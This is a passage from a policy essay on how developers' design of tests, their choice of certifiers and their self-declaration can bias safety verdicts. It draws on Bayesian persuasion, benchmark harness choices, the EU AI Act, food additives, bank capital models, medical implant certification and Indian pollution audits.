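A developer that designs its own test can make a favorable verdict more likely without luck or secrecy. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report everything the investigation finds. The judge knows this, reasons perfectly, and knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, but still convicts 60% of all defendants.

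The example also works with a developer as the prosecutor and a regulator as the judge. Both think a new model has a 30% chance of being safe, lower than the 70% for products in the assessor example. The regulator approves a model if it is at least 50% confident that the model is safe. Without a test it would approve no models, and with a perfect test it would approve only the 30% that are safe.

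To do better, the developer deliberately designs a test that is slightly inaccurate. Out of 100 such models, 30 are safe, and the test passes all of them. The regulator will accept a pass as long as at least half of the models that pass are safe, so the test can also pass 30 of the 70 unsafe models. In total 60 models pass, half of them safe, and the regulator approves all 60 without having been told anything false.

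No other test could win more approvals. Call the prior probability that a model is safe m, the confidence that the regulator requires t, and the share of models approved A. At least a fraction t of the approved models must be safe, so the safe and approved models make up at least A × t of the total. They can't outnumber all the safe models, which make up m. Therefore A × t ≤ m, and the most the developer can win is:

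A = m / t

With m = 0.3 and t = 0.5, this gives 60%. If the regulator requires 90% confidence, the limit falls to 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. The test can then let through only about 3 unsafe models along with the 30 safe ones, which is 1 in 21 of the unsafe ones.

The developer's blunter test does not make the regulator's decisions more accurate. Without any test, the regulator could reject every model and be right about 70 out of 100. With the test, it rightly approves 30 and rightly rejects 40, which is again 70. Every model that fails is unsafe, but the developer has made a pass only just convincing enough for approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in general, the best test for the persuader has both features.

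This gives a regulator a reason to ask for more confidence than it strictly needs. If it sticks to a 90% bar, it is right about nearly 97 models out of 100. But this works only if the developer believes the regulator will stick to it. If the developer expects the regulator to approve a model that is only 60% likely to be safe, it will design the test for that lower bar. The pass mark is therefore worth fixing in advance, even if the developer designs everything else.

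The regulator is in an even weaker position if it starts out optimistic. If it already thinks a model is 60% likely to be safe and requires only 50% for approval, it will approve the model untested. The developer then gains nothing from an informative test, and its best strategy is to avoid one.

#### How well the persuasion model fits AI

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the developer cannot hide or distort the result, that the regulator sees exactly how the test works, and that both start with the same beliefs. They also let the developer design any test. This last assumption overstates the developer's power, because real tests are cruder and no one can build one that passes exactly three in seven unsafe models.

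Most of the other assumptions are unrealistically favorable to the regulator. AI developers usually know a lot about a model from internal tests before they commission a formal one. They can leave results out of a report, and they sometimes redact details that an outsider would need to judge the test. A regulator that doesn't understand how poorly a test discriminates between models may also treat a pass as proof. In the extreme case, the developer could design a test that every model passes and win approval every time. The 60% is therefore a ceiling only if the regulator understands the test and gets an honest report of it.

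*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies persuasion through a report that may not be honest. The body that issues the report is sometimes under the persuader's influence and then announces whatever the persuader wants. The audience can't tell when this has happened.

Suppose, in the 50% example, that the developer can sometimes get the testing body to report a pass whatever the result. The regulator can tolerate passes for 30 of the 70 unsafe models. If the developer's influence produces 20 of those passes, the developer can make the real test stricter so that it lets through only 10 more, and the regulator will still approve 60 models. But if the chance of influence rises above three in seven, or about 43%, influence alone produces more than 30 unsafe passes. A pass then no longer convinces the regulator, and approvals fall from 60% to zero. So a developer has a selfish reason to keep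 its assessor reasonably, though not completely, independent.

### Choosing between lenient and strict certifiers

Developers who can't choose the test may still be able to choose who judges them. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) gives a reason why weak products might go to strict certifiers rather than lenient ones. Its model covers anyone who needs a certifier to vouch for an idea, such as a company that wants others to adopt its technical standard. In the model, certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the idea's owner and how much they care about quality for users. The owner picks a certifier, the certifier studies the idea, and users then decide whether to adopt it.

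Suppose users score quality from 0 to 100 and will adopt a product only if they expect it to score at least 75. An established developer's products could score anything from 40 to 100, with every value equally likely. A lenient certifier passes anything above 50. Certified products therefore score 75 on average, which is just enough for users to adopt them. The established developer can use the lenient certifier, and 83% of its products will pass.

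Users expect less of an unknown developer, whose products could score anything from 0 to 80. Those that earned the lenient certificate would score between 50 and 80, averaging 65, so nobody would adopt them. This developer needs a strict certifier that passes only products above 70, which raises the average to 75. Only one in eight of its products will pass, but users will adopt the ones that do.

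So an owner does best with the most lenient certifier that users will still believe. The unknown developer could also get users to accept a product with an expected score of 65 by offering a concession, such as a lower price. According to Lerner and Tirole, owners who can't get their preferred certifier must make more concessions than they would like.

Some evidence suggests that this happens. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, studied the bodies that adopt technical standards. Better standards tended to go to bodies friendlier to technology owners, and those bodies demanded fewer concessions from the owners. These are correlations, but they fit the model's predictions.

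If the same were true of AI, a company's choice of a friendly assessor could be a sign that users already had good reason to trust its model. But this result depends on users knowing how strict each certifier is. If they can't tell, the unknown developer will also go to the lenient certifier, and users will assume its certified products average a score of 75 when they average 65.

That is closer to the situation in AI. Few outsiders can compare how strict the evaluators of the most capable models are, and most of these evaluators have short public records. Published disagreements help outsiders judge strictness. Readers can learn more about METR's strictness from its finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research than they would from a long list of approvals.

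Lerner and Tirole also found that regulating the choice of certifier could not improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and that partial regulation made society worse off when standards were attractive. But in their model, the people who rely on the certificate also decide whether to adopt the product. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI system never chose to adopt that system, so they cannot insist on a stricter certifier. This is a reason for regulation that the basic model leaves out.

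### What a test setup did to one AI score

Changing the test setup can affect a result far more than picking the luckiest of several runs. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, runs some models under two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal software, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses the memory features that the developer built for its own models.

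| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The choice of setup also affects which model appears to lead. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, but Faisal notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%.

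A few months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had blamed the low scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on two features of the standard software around the model. After every move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

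OpenAI argued that its own products run this way, so the higher score was a better guide to real use. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both are right, because the standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapted one is better for finding out what an OpenAI customer can get a model to do.

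The problem arises when a reader sees only one of the two scores. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort under each setup and published all twelve scores, which ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9%. ARC Prize had published both headline figures on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, so anyone who looked could find the lower one.

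The twelve scores also show the effect of each kind of choice separately. At maximum effort, switching to the adapted setup raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, a gain of 35.9 points. Picking the best effort level within the adapted setup added only another 1.3 points. Repeating the test on the standard setup would not have revealed the difference, because it was not random variation.

On a test of dangerous abilities, the developer has the opposite incentive, to choose the setup that gives a lower score. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured skill at hacking, and a safety framework called for stronger safeguards above 80%. GPT-6.2 Astra would score below that threshold on the standard setup and far above it on OpenAI's own. The standard setup would then be the lenient one, even though it looks neutral. OpenAI's setup would be a better measure of the danger, because it matches how people would actually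 use the model.

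## When the maker declares its own product compliant

An AI developer with its own safety framework writes the rules and also judges whether it has met them. A European teddy bear maker usually judges its own compliance too, but against requirements that other people wrote.

### How a teddy bear gets its CE mark

EU toy law sets out essential requirements, which describe the result a maker must achieve but not how to test for it. For example, no part of a toy for children under three, including any part that comes off, may be small enough to swallow or inhale. The law does not specify how hard a child might pull on a teddy bear's eye.

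A harmonised standard supplies that detail. The European Commission asks European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write one, and committees of experts draft it. Under the toy standard EN 71-1, testers pull on the eye with 90 newtons, about the weight of 9 kilograms, for ten seconds. If the eye comes off, it must not fit inside a cylinder about as wide as a toddler's throat.

Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The presumption extends only to those requirements, so a toy bear that passes the pull test could still contain a toxic dye. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a guide from the German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, warns that even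 a listed standard may not cover every necessary aspect.

Makers don't have to use harmonised standards, but a toymaker may assess its own toy only if it follows these standards, which others wrote. If it departs from them, it must have a notified body examine a sample.

The toymaker then puts together a technical file containing the design, the list of materials, a safety assessment and the test results. It signs a declaration of conformity, which names the toy and the laws and standards it meets, and adds the CE mark to the toy. Nobody outside the company has to see the file at this stage, but the company must keep it for ten years.

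Outside checks come after the toy goes on sale. National market surveillance authorities can demand the file, buy the bear in a shop and repeat the pull test. If the eye comes off, they can order the maker to fix the toy, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and they can warn other countries through a shared alert system. Similar steps apply to many other goods. ICAEW (2022), an accountants' professional body, lists machinery, electrical equipment and drones among the products that carry the CE mark, although the riskiest products in some of these groups need a notified body.

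### How often the declarations are wrong

Official inspections find a lot of false declarations. When the European Commission proposed stronger enforcement in December 2017, it reported that 32% of the toys and 58% of the electronics that authorities had inspected broke EU rules on safety or consumer information. In 2023 the European Chemicals Agency reported that inspectors from 26 countries had checked more than 2,400 consumer products for hazardous chemicals and found that over 400 broke the law. Among electrical devices such as chargers, cables and headphones, 52% failed, mostly because of lead in the solder.

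Inspectors usually look where they expect to find problems, so these figures don't show that half of all chargers are illegal. Suppose 1,000 models of toy are on sale and 100 of them break the rules. Guided by complaints and past experience, inspectors test 60 of the illegal models and 90 of the legal ones. In that case 40% of the tested models fail, although only 10% of those on sale are illegal.

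The figures can also be too low, since a campaign that tests for lead will miss a loose battery cover. And some of the failures the Commission found were missing labels or instructions, which may not make a product dangerous. Nobody can work out the overall rate of false declarations from these campaigns, because that would take a random sample of products and a full set of tests on each one.

Still, the inspections show that a CE mark alone is weak evidence of compliance, at least for the kinds of product that inspectors already suspect. The inspectors also had an outside standard to apply. They could call a charger illegal because the law limits the lead in its solder, whereas the same charger might have passed if the manufacturer had set the limit.

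### Food ingredients judged by chosen experts

American food law gives companies much more freedom. A new food additive normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can be sold, but in 1958 Congress exempted substances, such as vinegar and salt, that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). A company can decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, using experts it selects, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA.

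FDA rules set part of the standard by requiring a reasonable certainty that the ingredient is not harmful under the conditions of its intended use. But the company chooses the experts who decide how much evidence is enough, so in practice it has great influence over that decision.

*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner, Alger, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2013) examined who these experts were, using all 451 GRAS notices that companies voluntarily sent the FDA between 1997 and 2012.

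| Who made the safety decision | Share of notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer chose | 13.3% |
| A panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consulting firm | 64.3% |
| A standing panel chosen by an independent third party | 0% |

The 290 panels had an average of 3.5 members. One person sat on 128 of them (44%), and at least one of the ten busiest panellists sat on 78%. This doesn't prove that any decision was wrong. Few people may have the right expertise, and companies may choose the same experts because they are good. But a panellist who hopes for more work also has a reason to avoid a reputation for saying no.

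The study covered only the companies that chose to notify the FDA. Those that kept their decisions private might have used weaker evidence, and outsiders have no list of them. In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a lentil dish from the American company Daily Harvest, which blamed an ingredient called tara flour. The FDA did not confirm the cause, but two years later it concluded that tara flour did not qualify as GRAS.

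To end the secrecy, the FDA proposed a rule on 11 August 2026 that would require companies to notify it of their GRAS decisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026). The public can comment until 9 December. Companies still wouldn't need approval, and could start selling an ingredient before sending the notice and continue while the FDA reviews it, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?*. For ingredients already on sale, companies could at first use a shorter form without the supporting safety data, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*.

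Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026) puts the compliance deadline at 18 months after the proposed rule takes effect, which would be 60 days after publication. Even if the FDA published a final rule on the day comments close, companies would have until August 2028 to comply. Arnall Golden Gregory expects a serious legal challenge.

Mandatory notices would let the FDA and outside scientists find decisions they could not otherwise have questioned, but the company would still choose the experts.

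### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. The international Basel rules set the minimum. Under the standard method, a €100 loan to a company without a credit rating typically requires €8 of capital.

Since Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank may instead estimate the risk with its own model if its supervisor approves it. The bank estimates each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay within a year. A formula written by the regulators turns this estimate into a capital requirement.

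In an example published by the Basel Committee, a bank needs €7.39 of capital for every €100 it lends to a company with a 1% probability of default. If the bank estimates the probability at 0.5%, it needs only €5.57. The regulators chose the formula, but the bank can cut its requirement by a quarter by halving its estimate, and it has a reason to do so because capital is expensive.

In *The limits of model-based regulation* (2016), Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested whether banks took advantage of this. German banks moved their loans to the new method one portfolio at a time, following plans agreed with the supervisor, so a bank's own estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not yet for others. They used loan-level data to compare the banks' estimates with the defaults that followed.

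Where the estimates counted towards capital requirements, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had predicted. The financial crisis could explain some of the gap, since models built in good years underestimate defaults in bad ones. But the researchers found no such underestimate for loans still under the standard method, which went through the same crisis.

Banks also charged higher interest rates on loans made under the model-based method, although those loans had lower official risk. This suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk when they set rates, even as they reported lower figures to the regulator. The supervisor had approved the models in advance, but this did not prevent the underreporting.

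Regulators responded with an output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from using its own model. Under the final Basel III rules, the total risk a bank reports, measured as risk-weighted assets, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give.

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard method and €50 billion under its own models. At 8%, it would need €8 billion of capital under the first and €4 billion under the second. The full floor, 72.5% of the standard figure, would raise its risk-weighted assets to €72.5 billion and its capital requirement to €5.8 billion. Lowering its own estimates further would not reduce that requirement. The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50% in 2025 to 72.5% in 2030. In 2026 the floor is 55%, so this bank would need €4.4 billion.

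The floor lets a bank keep a model that may reflect real knowledge of its customers, and it limits the damage if the bank uses the model dishonestly. But a bank whose models give €90 billion could still dishonestly lower that figure to €72.5 billion before the floor stopped it. Because the floor applies to the bank's total, cautious estimates for mortgages can also offset optimistic ones for company loans. And the floor works only if the standard method measures risk reasonably well, because a limit based on a poor measure could allow too much risk.

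### Does self-declaration work for low-risk goods?

More than half of the electrical devices in the chemicals campaign failed. Even allowing for how inspectors choose products, that is a lot of false declarations. This is a problem for the argument, often made, that self-declaration suits low-risk products, because a phone charger is fairly low-risk.

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, even though cars are involved in tens of thousands of deaths there every year. The federal road safety agency writes those standards but doesn't approve models before sale. It buys cars from dealers, crashes some of them into barriers to test them, and can order recalls. The system has faults, but carmakers have used it for more than half a century.

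Low risk mainly reduces the harm from a false declaration. It doesn't make the declaration more likely to be true, and it may make a false one harder to notice. Buyers can't see lead in a charger's solder, whereas a car's brakes failing will probably lead to an investigation.

The car system has a specific test that the carmaker did not write and that an outsider can repeat on a car bought from a dealer. The carmaker is also a large company that cannot easily disappear when the regulator orders a recall. An online seller outside the EU that ships chargers under a new name every few months may have little to fear from a recall order.

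The chance of being caught matters as well as the penalty. Suppose a company saves €20,000 by skipping a test, and authorities check one product in 50. Skipping the test pays unless getting caught costs the company more than €1 million (€20,000 × 50). If authorities check one product in 500, the cost has to exceed €10 million. A country that allows self-declaration but spends little on inspections therefore needs very large penalties, and a small seller may not be able to pay them.

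Recalling a toy with a loose eye can protect most of the children who own one. A recall helps much less if the first failure could kill thousands of people, or if the harm builds up for years before anyone sees it. Checks after sale come too late for such products, however good the test is.

### Self-declaration under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the same compliance procedures as toy law, but for most high-risk AI systems it omits one of the safeguards. Some high-risk systems are those with sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, grading students, deciding who gets credit and helping the police. The rest are AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as toys and medical devices. The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

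A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before sale. Under internal control, the provider (the Act's word for the developer or seller) does this itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and checks that it designed and developed the AI system as documented. In the alternative procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system.

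The table shows who carries out the assessment. It draws on the European Commission's *Article 43* and the amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments also set the dates.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III other than biometrics, such as hiring, education, credit and border control | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
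| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems where it has not, or where no such standards exist | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

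Much like a toymaker, a company that sells biometric systems can assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, and otherwise needs an outside assessment. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority carries out that assessment. In other cases the provider normally chooses the notified body, but the Omnibus made an exception for some large companies. If a provider builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, or into a very large online platform, the European Commission generally takes charge of any required outside assessment and assigns it to a notified body. The provider still pays for the assessment but can't choose who does it.

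AI in regulated products follows the product's existing assessment procedure. A toymaker that could assess its own toy by applying harmonised standards can still do so after adding an AI safety component, provided it also applies standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The Omnibus removed machinery from this arrangement, and the Commission will add AI requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028.

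The other uses in Annex III lack this safeguard. A company that sells software for screening job applicants assesses its own system even if no harmonised standard exists or the company doesn't follow one. Without such a standard, the company has to interpret the Act's essential requirements itself, including an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an acceptable level of remaining risk.

Suppose the software wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 13% of qualified women. The company has to decide whether that difference is acceptable, so it both sets the pass mark and judges the result. Authorities can disagree later, but they have no equivalent of the 90-newton pull test to cite. They may never hear about the problem, because a rejected applicant can't see how the software treated everyone else.

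Companies also make the first decision about whether the rules apply. The Act lets a provider conclude that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons and register the system. In July 2026, the European Union reduced the information required for registration, but authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

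#### The missing standards

Harmonised standards could narrow this discretion, but most of them don't exist yet. The Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, most of which were due to apply from August 2026.

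The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that it covers quality management. It has given a presumption of conformity since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A quality management standard deals with how a company organises its work. It can require a procedure for testing accuracy without setting how accurate a hiring system must be.

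Standards for the AI systems themselves have not yet been published. The draft on risk management went out for comment in May 2026, according to the cover page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A draft cybersecurity standard went out for comment the same month, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists its publication for January 2027. If the other standards were still unpublished in December 2027, every biometric system newly covered by the rules would need an outside assessment, but hiring software would not.

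To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the final vote if it did well in the public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this exceptional measure, under which comments from the enquiry will go into the next version of the standard. A draft may therefore be published with a weakness that someone has already pointed out. The European Commission still reviews each finished standard against the Act before listing it, according to its *General FAQ*.

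A company cannot write a harmonised standard alone, but its employees can sit on the committee that does. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the AI committee came from companies or consultancies. Their technical knowledge is useful, and they don't all want the same thing, since a company with strict safeguards may want its competitors to need them too. But the industry as a whole gains from a standard that is easy to meet, and the people whose job applications the software rejects are unlikely to be on the committee. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that in late November 2026 the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

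Even after December 2027, many systems will not need the assessment at first. A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess hiring software and the other uses that providers now assess alone. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. To judge the first, authorities would have to test a random sample of these systems, because testing only suspect systems would leave the same uncertainty as the inspections of toys and chargers.

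## When the maker picks and pays its assessor

Under the AI Act, as under most EU product law, a company that needs a notified body usually chooses and pays it. The body charges for reviewing the design, inspecting the factory and checking later that nothing has changed, and it earns nothing from makers who choose another body. *From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients whose metal hips failed, points out that the maker of an implant also compiles the evidence the body reviews, and doesn't have to publish it.

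Makers can choose because a certificate from any notified body is valid throughout the EU. A French or Chinese company can use a Slovak body. American implant makers have no such choice because the FDA itself assesses whether they may sell a device (Cohen, 2012, *Notified bodies*).

The European arrangement has some advantages. No single office can delay every product, bodies can specialise, and governments don't have to employ experts on everything from pacemakers to lifts. But the bodies compete for customers, and a maker may care more about a quick and easy review than a thorough one.

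### The fake hip

In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and *The Daily Telegraph* investigated how this competition worked for high-risk implants. They posed as representatives of a fictitious Chinese company that wanted to sell a fictitious artificial hip called the Changi TMH, short for "total metal hip". Medical experts had modelled the design on a real hip recalled for safety reasons in 2010. When a hip's ball and socket are both metal, they can shed debris that damages the surrounding tissue.

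The reporters approached 14 of the EU's 78 notified bodies, according to *Undercover action*, an editorial by the *BMJ*'s editor (Godlee, 2012). The news site Mesh Medical Device News Desk reports that only four of the 14 raised concerns about the implant. A representative of a Czech body told the reporters that the body was on their side, not the patients'. One body's fee depended on whether the product passed, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*.

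Some of the sales pitches came from partner firms in Asia. The Daily Telegraph's *Faulty medical implants investigation* (2012) describes a meeting with the Seoul representative of ITC, a Czech notified body. The Seoul firm quoted $17,000 for certification, four times what ITC's own office had suggested, and another $12,000 for advice on how to get the certificate. Notified bodies are not supposed to sell such advice, because they could then be judging their own work. The firm's president said the certifier and the consultancy were independent, but an employee later admitted the same people worked for both.

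The firm's general manager said it had never had an application rejected. Another employee said approval was easier in Europe than in America because makers paid the notified bodies, which therefore wanted applications to succeed. The firm later called the meeting a private talk and said its staff might have exaggerated. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes the presentation as an offer to effectively guarantee the hip's access to the European market.

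The reporters submitted a full application to one body, EVPU in Slovakia. *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, by the international investigative journalism network ICIJ, reports that EVPU staff had told them on hidden camera that its price was good and its work very fast. EVPU accepted the design and said it would approve the hip after seeing the manufacturing documents and visiting the factory, but approval went no further because there was no factory.

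The bodies and their regulators disputed what this showed. According to The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia accused of licensing dangerous replacement joints made in Asia* (2012), EVPU's director accused the reporters of manipulating the evidence, and the Slovak office responsible for EVPU described the institute's response as non-binding "consultations". The reporters had also made inquiries in Hungary, where the health regulator found that no notified body had issued a certificate, signed a contract or even made an offer. *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*, from Hungary's Ministry of Human Resources, adds that the Hungarian bodies knew about the risks of such hips and had too little data on this one to go further.

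We can't tell from the investigation how often notified bodies approved dangerous implants. The reporters did not choose the 14 bodies at random, and salespeople may promise more than assessors would deliver. Only EVPU received the full application, and it had not yet made a final decision. A factory visit might have raised new doubts, although the danger lay in the design, which EVPU had already accepted.

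But a maker needs only one lenient body, so a single willing assessor could undermine the work of 77 careful ones. Makers may also have been able to work out which bodies to approach. In a published response to *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (2012), the *BMJ*'s main article on the investigation, a reader noted that three competing German bodies had quite different policies on clinical data.

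The law already prohibited makers from applying to several bodies at once, but the reporters were still able to ask about price, speed and requirements before they applied to one.

### The breast implants that fooled an assessor

People often mention the fake hip together with the breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had a certificate for implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but it filled many of them with industrial silicone to save money. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. According to ICIJ, more than 18,600 women in France had PIP implants removed. There is no sign that the fraud succeeded because PIP shopped for a lenient assessor.

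The notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German company. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial silicone. It did not examine PIP's purchase records or test finished implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to examine records, test devices or arrive unannounced, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeals court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

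A public agency that made the same announced visits might have been fooled too. Choosing the assessor at random would not have solved the problem, but testing implants bought from a hospital probably would have. The makers of the fake hip, by contrast, hid nothing about its design, and an assessor was still willing to accept it.

### How the EU tightened the rules

European officials knew about the risks of competition before either scandal. In 2008 the European Commission found that notified bodies were routinely certifying new high-risk implants without seeing supporting evidence, according to ICIJ. The Commission proposed, among other solutions, letting the European Medicines Agency assess these devices, as it already did for many drugs. Of the 200 responses to its consultation, 117 came from manufacturers, trade associations, notified bodies, consultants and experts, and only 33 from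 healthcare workers and academics. Industry and the notified bodies firmly opposed the idea, while most doctors, academics, patients and consumers supported it.

The Commission dropped the idea of a central regulator in 2012, arguing that it would be expensive and slow, and that Europe's faster system was as safe as America's. It supported the comparison with studies by Boston Consulting Group. ICIJ found that industry lobby groups had paid for those studies, so the makers helped to choose the evidence as well as the assessors. The worry about delay may still have been reasonable, and delays did follow even without a central regulator.

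In response to the *Telegraph* articles, the notified bodies' association, Team-NB, agreed to make its voluntary code of conduct compulsory for members, according to its *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article*. The code covered staff competence and assessment methods, but the assessors were setting these rules for themselves.

In 2013 the Commission stopped EU countries from authorising notified bodies without outside scrutiny. Experts from the Commission and other EU countries joined the national authority in inspecting these bodies, an arrangement called a joint assessment. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies visit factories unannounced at least once every three years.

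The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and began to apply in May 2021, went further. Every notified body had to seek authorisation again under stricter rules. The regulation made unannounced visits compulsory, though only once every five years, and required the bodies to test samples of the product. They may not tie their staff's pay to the results of assessments, and they must publish their standard fees.

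It also made shopping for a lenient notified body easier to detect, except when a maker goes to the most lenient one first. A maker applying to a new body must disclose any earlier refusal and any application it withdrew before another body reached a decision. When a maker withdraws an application, the body that received it must inform the other notified bodies.

The number of notified bodies fell from 78 in 2012 to 58 by 2018, according to PMLive's *Medical devices probe uncovers need for "drastic regulatory changes"*. The member of the European Parliament quoted in The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests* said that Commission inspections had closed a number of them, some of which were "not fit for purpose". About 20 had authorisation under the new regulation when it took effect. Part of the fall was due to Brexit, because British bodies lost their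 status. By 2025 the number had recovered to about 50.

The surviving bodies could not keep up. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. Some makers had also applied late or with incomplete files. In 2023 the EU gave makers of devices already on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, to obtain new certificates. A long queue probably makes it harder for makers to demand easy treatment, because an overloaded body doesn't need any particular customer. But patients may have to wait for useful devices, and some makers may stop selling them.

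In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation. Among other changes, certificates would generally no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would review them periodically instead. That would free assessors for new work and would also remove the fixed date by which a maker has to win approval again.

Throughout all these reforms, makers have continued to choose their notified bodies and pay them.

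### What happened when factories no longer chose their auditors

The best evidence on companies choosing and paying their own assessors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many of its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, normally by an auditor they hire and pay themselves. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollutants, and reports the readings to the state regulator.

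On paper, this system barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But factories in the study that used the normal system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

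In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly assigned 233 factories to a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one.

| | Normal system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
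| Who paid | The factory | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well readings matched the repeats |

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat the readings at some of those factories, to find out how often auditors under the normal system gave false passes. Auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. Auditors put 73% of readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% when the engineers repeated them. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking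 suspiciously good.

The pattern was similar across all the pollutants.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Normal system | New system |
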